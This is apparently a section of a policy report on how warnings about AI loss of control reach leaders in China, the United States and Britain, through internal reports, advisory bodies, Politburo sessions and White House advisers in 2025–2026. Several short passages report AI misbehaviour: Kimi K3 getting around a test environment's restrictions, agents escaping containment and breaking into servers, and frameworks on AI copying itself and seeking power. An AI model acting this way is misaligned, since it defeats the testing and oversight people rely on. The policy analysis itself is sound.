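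Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. The rules classify incidents by the damage they cause, such as how many people's data leaks, so they would probably not cover a model that deceived its developers without causing such damage. Local officials who have courted an AI company may also withhold information they receive, as the propaganda department in Pan and Chen's study did.

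Staff at Chinese AI companies have little protection if they report their employer to the authorities. The 2023 rules let users complain but contain nothing on employees. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations, but that promise is less useful when the state is responsible for the violation or has vouched for the company. The state secrets law, which the legislature tightened in 2024, gives people at firms with government contracts another reason to keep quiet. Chinese engineers also can't turn to an independent newspaper or a hostile legislator, as the American engineer Allan McDonald could after the Challenger disaster.

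Foreign testers can fill part of this gap. Britain's institute tested Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, in 2026. Moonshot is known for models that anyone can download, and a government that has a copy can test it without the developer's permission or redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release their strongest models this way, although they admit evaluators to their offices. But a downloaded model comes without the developer's training records, internal incident reports or unreleased versions. Testers also get it only after release, when the developer can no longer recall the copies.

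## How warnings about AI reach the top in China

A Chinese engineer who is worried about an AI system has to warn national leaders through channels the party runs. Outsiders can follow some of these. Scholars publish papers and sit on advisory committees, and the state news agency, Xinhua, summarises the lectures experts give to the Politburo. But the party also relies on secret reports, and a warning that embarrassed somebody would probably have to go in one.

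### Secret reports and notes in the margin

Internal reference reports (neican) are restricted documents that give Chinese officials information the public press leaves out. Xinhua's journalists write many of them, as do ministries, think tanks and universities. A draft runs to a few pages, and an editor or a superior decides whether to send it on. In the leader's office, aides choose which of the day's reports he will see. He may then write a comment (pishi) on one. Subordinates treat the comment as an instruction, and a single sentence can set several ministries to work. If he only circles his name, that usually means just that he has read the report.

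Wen-Hsuan Tsai, a political scientist in Taiwan, described this in *Asian Survey* in 2015 as a distinctively Chinese way of making policy. A leader can act on a single page without waiting for the ministries to agree.

The best-known case in science policy is a letter of 3 March 1986, in which four senior scientists, among them the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang, urged Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, to keep up with foreign advances in high technology. Two days later Deng wrote on the letter that the matter needed a quick decision. The 863 Programme, a state research fund named after the letter's date, followed within the year. The scientists reached Deng quickly, but they were asking the state to build something, which is easier to agree to than a request to hold back.

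The party also avoids depending on one source. In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov compared China with communist Europe and argued that communist regimes ease the dictator's dilemma by running several information services. Party offices, state security and journalists report separately, and citizens can send in complaints. Dimitrov writes mainly about popular discontent, though, and a police informer who can report a strike is unlikely to notice an AI model cheating in its tests.

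Everyone who writes these reports answers to a superior, which can discourage them from passing on bad news. The propaganda department that Pan and Chen studied forwarded to the province only 42% of the complaints it logged. Scholars also have a milder reason to hold back, because many Chinese universities count a national leader's comment towards promotion, and a report that pleases the leader is more likely to earn one.

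Fear may be making this worse. RBC's *Китайские чиновники стали бояться принимать решения из-за кадровых чисток Си Цзиньпина* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes officials who avoid taking initiative and hide bad news from Xi Jinping because of his purges. It describes damage to economic policy and appointments, and AI may be different, but a warning about AI would pass through the same hierarchy.

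Nearly all internal reference reports and leaders' comments on them stay secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Xi has read a report about losing control of AI, or what he wrote on it.

### Scientists who advise the state

According to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, technology executives dominate American debates on AI policy, but Chinese executives are less eager and less free to shape public debate. Sheehan argues that academics have more influence in China because they fill the government's advisory bodies. An idea typically moves from scholars' papers and talks to an expert committee, then into a ministry's guidance, and sometimes into a party document that regulators have to turn into rules.

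Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on three prominent researchers, explains that sensible scholars do not contradict a settled party line, but have considerable freedom until the leadership has decided. For years the party had no settled line on whether people could lose control of AI, so scientists could voice their worries publicly.

Evangelista left open whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders, but on AI a handful clearly do. Xi wrote a public letter in 2024 praising Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council and has lectured the Politburo three times. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, runs a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks on AI with American think tanks.

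However, the scientists' access is no longer unusual, and they now have to compete with company founders who bring good news. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, soon met both the premier and Xi. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes the leadership's new confidence and its push for local governments to deploy AI faster.

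### What a Politburo study session is for

The Politburo, the party's 24 top officials, meets roughly every seven weeks for a study session of about two hours. An expert usually lectures, and Xi gives a speech. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, party staff choose the lecturer and work on the text with him until it fits the leader's priorities, which probably limits his chance to raise a warning of his own. One professor said he had prepared for more than three months, and some lecturers go through three dress rehearsals.

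Most lecturers at the Politburo's study sessions are also insiders. People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, the official list, covers 24 sessions between October 2022 and April 2026. Politburo members gave the talks themselves at four sessions, and professors or university heads lectured at eight. The lecturers at the other twelve came from the party, the ministries, the army or state research institutes.

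A study session is therefore weak evidence of whether an expert changed Xi's mind, and better evidence of what Xi wants other officials to hear. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions have dealt with technology, compared with around 15% between 2018 and 2023.

Only two Politburo study sessions have had AI as their main subject. Each came roughly two and a half years after a widely noticed foreign breakthrough. The October 2018 session followed AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the April 2025 session followed the release of ChatGPT. These gaps are long for a technology whose leading models change every few months.

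### Loss of control, from a research paper to Xi's speeches

Chinese scientists' warnings about loss of control are the best test of these channels, because the idea appears in dated documents at every level.

| Date | Who | What they wrote or said |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Politburo session | AI should be safe, reliable and controllable |
| 2021 | Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and five colleagues | An AI that improves itself would be catastrophic by default |
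| September 2021 | Expert committee of the science ministry | AI should always be under human control |
| October 2023 | Xi, launching a global initiative | AI should always remain under human control |
| July 2024 | Party's Central Committee | China should set up oversight systems for AI safety |
| September 2024 | Cyberspace regulator's framework | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control |
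| April 2025 | Xi, to the Politburo | AI brings "unprecedented" risks and needs monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| September 2025 | Regulator's second framework | The same danger might follow a sudden leap in intelligence |
| January 2026 | Xi, to the Politburo | Technology out of control is one of the new risks of future industries |
| July 2026 | Xi, at a conference in Shanghai | Governments must "forestall loss of control" of AI |

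Gao Wen, who directs a large state-backed laboratory, gave the Politburo's 2018 lecture. This does not show that he warned the leadership about runaway AI, because the official summary of the session does not mention such a warning and his paper on the subject came out three years later. The paper is also rather muddled. According to Logogram, it recommends evolutionary algorithms (programs that breed and select solutions) as a feasible way to give AI human values, then describes the same thing as extremely difficult a paragraph later. The paper mattered mainly because of Gao's position.

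Xue chaired the expert committee that wrote the line about human control in September 2021. The committee's document was guidance from one ministry and did not bind companies. The same year, regulators were writing binding rules on recommendation algorithms, and the safety assessments in those rules were meant to stop politically sensitive content.

In October 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Yao and Xue signed a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's founders, on the danger that AI could cause mass death and human extinction. Yao also became a convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists agree joint statements. The statement from the March 2024 dialogue in Beijing proposed red lines for AI developers, and the head of the Chinese company Zhipu also signed it. At a Shanghai conference that July, Yao warned that "if we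 don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

Xi endorsed the line about human control in October 2023, the same month that the paper co-written by Hinton and Bengio came out. The line probably came from the committee's text rather than the paper, since the committee had used almost the same words two years earlier.

The Central Committee's decision of July 2024 was a bigger step, because every part of the state has to respond to such a document. It listed AI safety after food, drugs and biosecurity in a passage on public emergencies, and covered AI-generated content in a separate section. This suggests that the drafters were thinking of large disasters, but the official explanation also mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, which makes their intention less clear. A later article in the *People's Daily* called for research on the safety of large models, but *How Some of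 China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that a provincial official from Jiangsu wrote the article.

Two months later, the regulator's framework described loss of control in detail. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework stated that nobody could rule out future AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself and becoming self-aware. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later referred to AI "breaking loose" and threatening human survival.

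Xi's language came later and was vaguer. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a specialist in computer vision, lectured the Politburo. Xinhua's summary of the session, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), includes one paragraph on risk from Xi's speech, which is a lot for such a summary, but the paragraph doesn't specify any kind of AI or accident. In January 2026 Xi told the Politburo to prepare for technology getting out of control, ethical lapses and misuse of data. In the published text, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Planning ahead for and developing future industries") (Xi, 2026), he also tells officials that they cannot deal with new technology like blind men feeling an elephant. That July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he finally spoke specifically about losing control of AI.

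The idea took about five years to get from a Chinese research paper to a speech by the national leader, and 16 months to get from the regulator's framework to Xi's first mention of technology out of control. It lost content as it rose, much as Tullock would have predicted. Gao warned of catastrophe by default, the framework described a rivalry for control, and Xi's speech included the risk as one item among several. But leaders' speeches are more general than technical documents, and Xi may know more than he says.

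Similar wording is weak evidence of influence. In February 2025 a new association led by Yao, Xue and others called for early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic risks, and ChinaTalk suggests that Xi's speech two months later echoed this call. But monitoring, early warning and emergency response are standard terms in Chinese disaster management, and the Central Committee had used some of them for biosecurity in 2024. Xue could have supplied the words as an expert on either AI or emergency management. His last lecture to the Politburo, in November 2019, was on emergency management.

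The same timing is a reason not to read too much into the whole record. Scientists could raise the general idea of loss of control with leaders without accusing anyone or contradicting a mayor or a minister. A report that a particular Chinese company's model had escaped from a test would implicate the company, and perhaps a city government that had invested in it. In December 2019, China had a system for reporting unexplained diseases, but hospitals did not use it for the first COVID-19 cases. Nobody has yet shown publicly what happens to a specific AI warning sent by the same route.

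In 2025, AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reported on a draft AI law proposed by academics. The draft, which was not a government bill, called for ministries to run special channels for whistleblowers and to punish companies that retaliate.

### The safety association

After Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, several Chinese groups competed to become the national equivalent, and some put up websites that seemed to claim they already were. The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing bodies, so the government did not have to choose one of the competing groups. Its listed telephone number and address are at Tsinghua.

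The association can meet foreign institutes on China's behalf and advise the government, and it gives Yao, Xue and the others an officially backed platform. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people but could not establish exactly how the association relates to the state.

As they described it in June 2025, it tested no models itself and showed few signs of taking on domestic work, so it could not do what Britain's institute does. Some members do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear, and membership gives them no right to inspect a company's unreleased systems. One surprising member is an industrial development centre under the industry ministry, which may be there to argue for growth.

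The association probably gets its influence through its members' other jobs. The expert who lectured the Politburo in January 2026, when Xi mentioned technology getting out of control, came from the Academy of Information and Communications Technology. He may have raised the subject, or party staff may have asked him to.

### What Xi may mean by control

This record could mean that China's leaders now share the scientists' concern. The evidence includes the disaster passage of 2024, the regulator's description of AI that copies itself, and the people Xi has honoured. Both men who lectured the Politburo on AI have written or spoken about its dangers, and Zheng has said that past technologies caused "disasters for humanity". In *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, published by DigiChina, a forum run from Stanford, Singer called Xi's April 2025 remarks his most direct acknowledgement of AI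 safety concerns up to then.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University, writing in the same forum, was struck by how little had changed. The summary did not mention chatbots, reasoning models or general AI, and the lecturer came from an older branch of the field. Party advisers also like to say that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A leader can be sincere about the risks of AI and still consider growth much more important.

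Another reading is that "control" means the party's control, or China's independence from foreign technology. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and the word for "controllable" is similarly ambiguous. In the April 2025 speech Xi called for "autonomously controllable" chips and software, meaning ones Washington could not cut off, and a few paragraphs later he called for AI to be controllable in the face of risks. Most of the binding rules fit this reading well, since they deal with what chatbots tell the public. But it can't explain the regulator's framework, which describes AI that copies itself and competes with humans for power.

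These statements may also serve diplomacy. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), compiled by an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI, collects encouraging statements by Chinese officials. All of them were made to audiences that included foreigners, at venues such as the UN, Davos or an international summit, though a collection about cooperation would naturally lean that way. Xi's Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), fits this pattern too. Its lines on human control sit beside an offer of 5,000 training places for developing countries and praise for a new Chinese-led AI organisation.

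In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that the models are close to the best, she says, China needs to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their worries. She leaves open whether the change is more than opportunism. In the same forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin doubts that Xi means by "loss of control" what Western researchers mean by misalignment.

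Diplomacy cannot explain all of these warnings either. Xi gave his January warning to the Politburo, in Chinese, in a speech mostly about industry. Logogram makes a similar point about the scientists, many of whom have voiced their fears to purely Chinese audiences.

All of these motives are probably at work, in different offices and perhaps in the same people. Xi has certainly heard the warning, which meets the strict meaning of recognition, but there is less evidence that he treats it as a matter for decision. The most practical step so far came in May 2026, when the regulator and other bodies issued guidance on AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's misbehaviour, and listed "operational loss of control" as a risk. But a broader AI law was still at the research stage in August 2026, two years after the Central Committee asked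 for oversight systems. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that month that China was speeding up the research.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

A binding rule on models that companies use only internally would be the clearest sign that China's leaders fear what AI models themselves might do. They would have no other reason to adopt one, because the public never sees these models, so they spread no politically sensitive content, and regulating them would impress few foreigners. China's existing rules don't cover them.

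An order that delayed or stopped a leading Chinese model on safety grounds would be almost as strong a sign, since it would hurt a national champion. Limits on free downloads would be harder to interpret. Arcesati mentions press reports that Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to Chinese models, and she can't tell whether the motive is safety or fear of losing know-how. Safety would be a more likely motive if officials applied the same limits inside China.

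A third test is how Chinese officials respond to an incident in August 2026, when, according to The Straits Times, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Regulators who shared the scientists' concern would want to know how it did so, and would ask Moonshot for its records. Officials concerned mainly with China's image would play the episode down. If they did investigate, they might well do so in secret, and outsiders would learn nothing from it.

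The association could also change. With money, staff and a right to examine unreleased models, it would become something like the British institute. More foreign conferences would suggest that its main job is still abroad. The best evidence that a warning had reached the top would be a leader's written comment on an internal reference report about loss of control, but such a comment may not become public for decades.

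### How Beijing answered the American warnings

Foreign warnings also reach Chinese officials, whose response depends heavily on who sends them. Warnings from scientists have been fairly well received. Bengio and Hinton wrote jointly with Yao and Xue, Chinese experts advised on the *International AI Safety Report*, and at Britain's Bletchley summit in 2023 China signed a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm.

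Warnings from company executives had less success. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said publicly that safety might require slowing down. Chinese media gave this some coverage, but the government did not react. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing for a slower pace, and Beijing responded within two days.

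Amodei had combined his warning with a strategy against China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machines to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He argued that America could slow down only as far as its lead allowed. To Beijing, this looked like asking China to fall behind first and be careful afterwards.

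Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script". Two days later it published Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), in which Chinese experts said that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown were both trying to contain China.

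State Security Minister Chen Yixin took a different line on 13 September, writing that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He believed the part of the American warnings about how powerful the models were, and concluded that China should strengthen its defences. Officials who think that way have a reason to want equally powerful models of their own.

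Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) looked beyond official statements in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* and found that state media had mostly attacked how Amodei talked about China and had said little about a slowdown. They argue that the party will always answer an attack on itself before a proposal. Chinese technology and policy experts were sceptical, some about Amodei's motives and others about whether a slowdown could work. Many Americans reacted the same way.

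The distrust is partly reasonable. Amodei runs a company that competes with Chinese ones and would gain from the controls he asked for, and in Crawford and Sobel's model a listener should discount advice from someone with an interest in the decision. But listeners should discount his proposals on chips more than his description of the danger, because Chinese scientists without such an interest had been describing the same danger for years.

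Officials' public dismissals are also a poor guide to what they say in private, as Kosygin's performance at Glassboro showed. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about the risks of the most advanced systems and interested in slower development as one response.

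## How warnings about AI reach the top in the United States and Britain

Chinese scientists' warnings about loss of control of AI took about five years to appear in a speech by Xi Jinping. A young American researcher posted a similar warning online in September 2026, and President Trump was arguing against it within a week. The researcher needed nobody's approval to publish, but the same openness lets people who disagree with a warning reach the president too.

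### The routes to a president

An American president has several sources of technical advice. Inside the White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy covers research and the national cyber director covers computer security. The intelligence agencies brief the president every day. The Commerce Department runs a small centre that tests AI models. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Trump's officials renamed it in June 2025 and again in the autumn of 2026. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

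*Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described a struggle for influence between the Commerce Department and the White House science office. Commerce controls export licences and the testing centre, while the science office has no regulatory powers, and one source dismissed it as a shop of "thinkers". A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news".

Congress can act on a warning that the president has ignored. Trump's advisers wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop it. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers submit their most advanced systems to government testing, but Congress has not passed their bill.

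Warnings also reach leaders through voters, but more slowly and less precisely. *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails*, a *Wall Street Journal* report (Schwartz, 2026), cites a Gallup poll of March 2026 in which nearly half of respondents strongly opposed building AI data centres in their area. This opposition is more about electricity, land and noise than about losing control of AI, though politicians may treat the two as one complaint.

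Company chiefs who know the president can reach him fastest. In July 2025 the administration let the chipmaker Nvidia resume sales of one of its AI chips to China, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. In September 2026 Trump phoned Huang while Huang was speaking on stage, and Huang put him on speakerphone for the audience. No White House office controls this access, and most of the people who have it sell AI or the chips it runs on.

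Sometimes a warning reaches a leader by accident. In 2023 President Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. That October Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

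### Who had Trump's ear

The most vocal figures in 2025 wanted fewer rules on AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the president's coordinator on AI, informally called the "AI czar". Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the advice was more divided by the autumn of 2026. The table combines her two accounts.

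| Adviser | Position | View of AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | AI czar until spring 2026, then outside adviser | Thinks existing laws are enough and opposes a new regulator |
| Emil Michael | Senior Pentagon official | Fears that new rules or a slowdown would reduce competition |
| Michael Kratsios | Head of the White House science office | Favours flexible rules that encourage investment |
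| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Encouraged some oversight behind the scenes |
| Susie Wiles | Chief of staff until November 2026 | Encouraged some oversight behind the scenes |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence, AI czar from October 2026 | Has the job of bringing the others together |

Of these, Wiles mattered most for much of 2026. According to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, she spent about eight months coordinating all the departments that dealt with AI. A chief of staff also controls much of what a president reads and whom he meets, so during those months the main official channel ran through somebody open to the warnings. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails.

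On 6 November, days after the Republicans lost control of Congress, Trump replaced Wiles as chief of staff with Stephen Miller, an adviser best known for his work on immigration (LAist, *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff*, 2026). Anyone who had spent the summer explaining AI risk to Wiles now had to start again with Miller. In a pluralist state, an ordinary change of staff can lead the government to stop recognising a danger. Something similar happened on a larger scale in January 2025, when a new president undid his predecessor's order in a day.

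### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. His reason was that researchers who saw the danger kept working because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to continue.

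Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay that angered Beijing, calling for the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman also asked the government to help arrange a coordinated slowdown. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Altman suggested Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for such a deal. Both Amodei and Altman said they were slowing their own companies' development as a precaution.

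On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face used the most formal route available, briefing the UN Security Council at the session where Yoshua Bengio described AI agents escaping their containment. The next evening OpenAI's Altman used one of the most personal routes, a White House state dinner for Xi that Huang, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also attended, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

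The routes worked well in September, when a technical warning went from a junior employee to the president in less than a week. A senior colleague confirmed it, and two rival chief executives added to it. In the model with ten chains, a leader should take such a warning seriously because the same alarm arrives from several directions. But the sources were less independent than they looked. Coxon had worked for both companies, Hubinger worked for one of them, and all four men had been part of the same debate for years. A sceptical president could fairly doubt that he was hearing four separate opinions.

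The warning also lost precision as it was passed on. Hubinger's "more than 10%" became "a 10% chance" in ABC News' summary. His figure was a personal estimate without a published method, so no one at the White House could have checked it as they might check a test result. In public, Trump responded to a demand for regulation and said little about AI agents breaking into other companies' servers.

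### Trump's reply

Trump pushed back three times in three days. On 13 September, flying home from Ireland, he told reporters he didn't want to fall behind China. The next day he wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". As Scribner (2026) reports in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, he also argued that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, that America was ahead of China, and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it.

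Schwartz reports that Trump wondered in a second post that day why industry leaders wanted regulation that could bankrupt them. He compared the safety fears to the accusations behind the impeachment proceedings of his first term. Meyer noticed the same habit in European officials, who judged the coronavirus by the last false alarm they remembered. Trump's last alarms were political attacks, and he treated this one as another. He also confused the safety fears with the opposition to data centres, which comes mostly from people with different worries.

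His most serious argument is the race with China. If America slowed down alone, Chinese companies might take the lead, a point Amodei also made in his own essay. But Amodei and Altman were asking for both countries to slow down, and the risk of falling behind is a weaker objection to that. The argument also depends on whoever builds the most powerful AI being able to control it. If Coxon is right that nobody knows how to do that, winning the race would not protect either country.

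A week after Coxon's post, Trump had heard the warning and rejected it in public. The warning therefore failed at belief, the fourth of the five stages, as the hypothesis about pluralist states predicted. His private view is less clear, because in 2020 he told Bob Woodward that the coronavirus was deadly while telling the public that it would soon be gone. In the September posts he boasted that his administration had stopped "AI 'people'" from doing bad or potentially bad things, so he seems to think that the companies could do harm and that he can handle them.

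On 19 September Trump promised to appoint a new AI czar and create an "AI force". He wrote that he would not "hinder or stifle" the industry but would be "looking for BAD", using the criminal and civil courts, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026). Ten days later, Gold's *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* (2026) reported that the plan seemed to have stalled. But by early October Clayton had the job, and a task force had 120 days to make recommendations. The task force's co-chair, Scott Kupor, said that no one in the administration disagreed with the president that "we need to win".

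### Warners with something to sell

Trump wrote that Amodei was "now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", and many people who dislike Trump also doubt Amodei's sincerity. Brosi Babic of the University of Hong Kong told *Fortune* that the essay was "self-serving editorializing", published as Chinese models were catching up with American ones. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would shut out smaller competitors. In September 2026, he added that Altman and Amodei could slow down whenever they liked without the government.

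Amodei answered the 2025 accusation in a public statement, saying that California's safety law, which Anthropic had supported, exempted small companies from its main duties, and that Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled firms. Both points are true, though refusing those sales also suits a company that wants to hold back its Chinese rivals. Altman responded to Sacks's later challenge by writing that no amount of competitive pressure from American companies "should justify recklessness". By then OpenAI and Anthropic had announced their own slowdowns, which were at least partly what Sacks was asking for, although outsiders cannot easily check how much either company slowed.

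Some people had more to lose than others by giving these warnings. Anthropic stood to gain from Amodei's warnings, which would have brought export controls on its competitors. Coxon gave up his job and said he was leaving the industry. Hubinger publicly admitted that his employer had no plan for the problem he was in charge of, which is hard to read as advertising. Sincere people can still be wrong, but a president who wanted to know whether the alarm was a sales technique could have learned more from Coxon and Hubinger than from Amodei, their chief executive.

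A second kind of doubt is about the diagnosis. Coxon told *Wired* that the Hugging Face breach in July had helped push him to speak out. For *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall talked to people who saw the same incident differently. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits called the events so far "security incidents" and thought better security practice was the more attainable place to start. Hall notes, however, that existing defences were developed against human attackers, who have to sleep. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, also a security company, was more worried than Dinaburg and thought that 10,000 cooperating agents would eventually find a way in.

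Security companies have an interest too, since they sell the remedy they recommend. Their reading also appeals to governments because improving computer security is politically easy and needs no agreement with China, whereas accepting Hubinger's estimate would mean deciding whether to stop. Dinaburg did not claim to have refuted the larger fear, and he admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work.

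### What the government did anyway

Trump's administration has gone further than his posts suggest. In June 2026 he signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order included a statement that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not offer them again until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a national security law website, concluded in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the result was a licensing system in practice.

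The order looks like a sign of recognition, since it hurt one of the country's leading AI companies, but there are other explanations. The administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Export controls are designed to keep technology away from foreigners, which suggests more worry about hackers and rival states than about a model its makers can't control. The request to OpenAI makes spite alone a less likely motive.

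The reviews have continued, and by October the Commerce Department had used them on leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi. Officials also rely on companies to police themselves, which the chief executives agreed to do after a White House meeting at the end of September. Kupor argues that outside audits and direct reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law, so a company that hid a danger from its investors would be in legal trouble. That may deter companies from hiding dangers, but it would bring a danger to light only if the auditors found it, and the report would go to directors, who answer to shareholders.

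Trump's public words therefore differ from his government's actions. Taken alone, his Truth Social posts could mislead an observer into thinking that the warnings had failed completely, and the June withdrawal could wrongly suggest that Washington was ready to stop dangerous models. The simplest explanation is that several officials recognised at least some of the dangers, particularly in hacking, and that Trump let them act as long as nobody called it regulation.

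### What the government kept back

The White House finished its AI testing framework at the end of July but would not reveal what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of power, requested it on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), a critic of the AI industry, thought them so uninformative that he subtitled his article, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, "Very partly".

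The refusal came next, in a letter dated 30 October that was reported in November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) says that officials found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and released none of them. The framework itself is seven pages long. The government cited the Act's exemptions for classified information, information protected by another law, and internal deliberations.

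Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a framework that explains how the government tests a model for hacking skills could help a company prepare its model for the test, or help a hacker. It is harder to justify keeping secret the names of the government's "trusted partners" and the legal authority for the arrangement, which Protect Democracy also wanted.

In another case, officials seem to have withheld a report without being ordered to, because they expected the next administration to object. In October 2024 a few dozen AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Virginia trying to make AI systems misbehave. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, helped to organise the exercise. The researchers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as getting one to leak personal data. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that NIST had written up the results by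 the end of Biden's term but never published them. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that officials had feared a clash with the incoming administration. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department commented.

A few months later, in 2025, they had better reason to be careful, because the administration dismissed several officials whose organisations had produced unwelcome findings.

| Date | Official | Finding | Government's explanation |
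|---|---|---|---|
| May | The two leaders of the National Intelligence Council | Venezuela's government was probably not directing a gang, contrary to Trump's case for deportations | To end the "politicization" of intelligence |
| 1 August | Erika McEntarfer, head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics | Hiring was weak, and 258,000 jobs in earlier estimates had not existed | Trump said, without evidence, that the figures were rigged |
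| August | General Jeffrey Kruse, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency | American bombing had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months | "Loss of confidence" |

None of these cases concerned AI, and in each the government could say that a president is entitled to officials he trusts. But the staff of a testing centre will know about them. An official who has to report that a leading American model is dangerous, to a president who has called such fears a hoax, might fear being fired as the head of labour statistics was.

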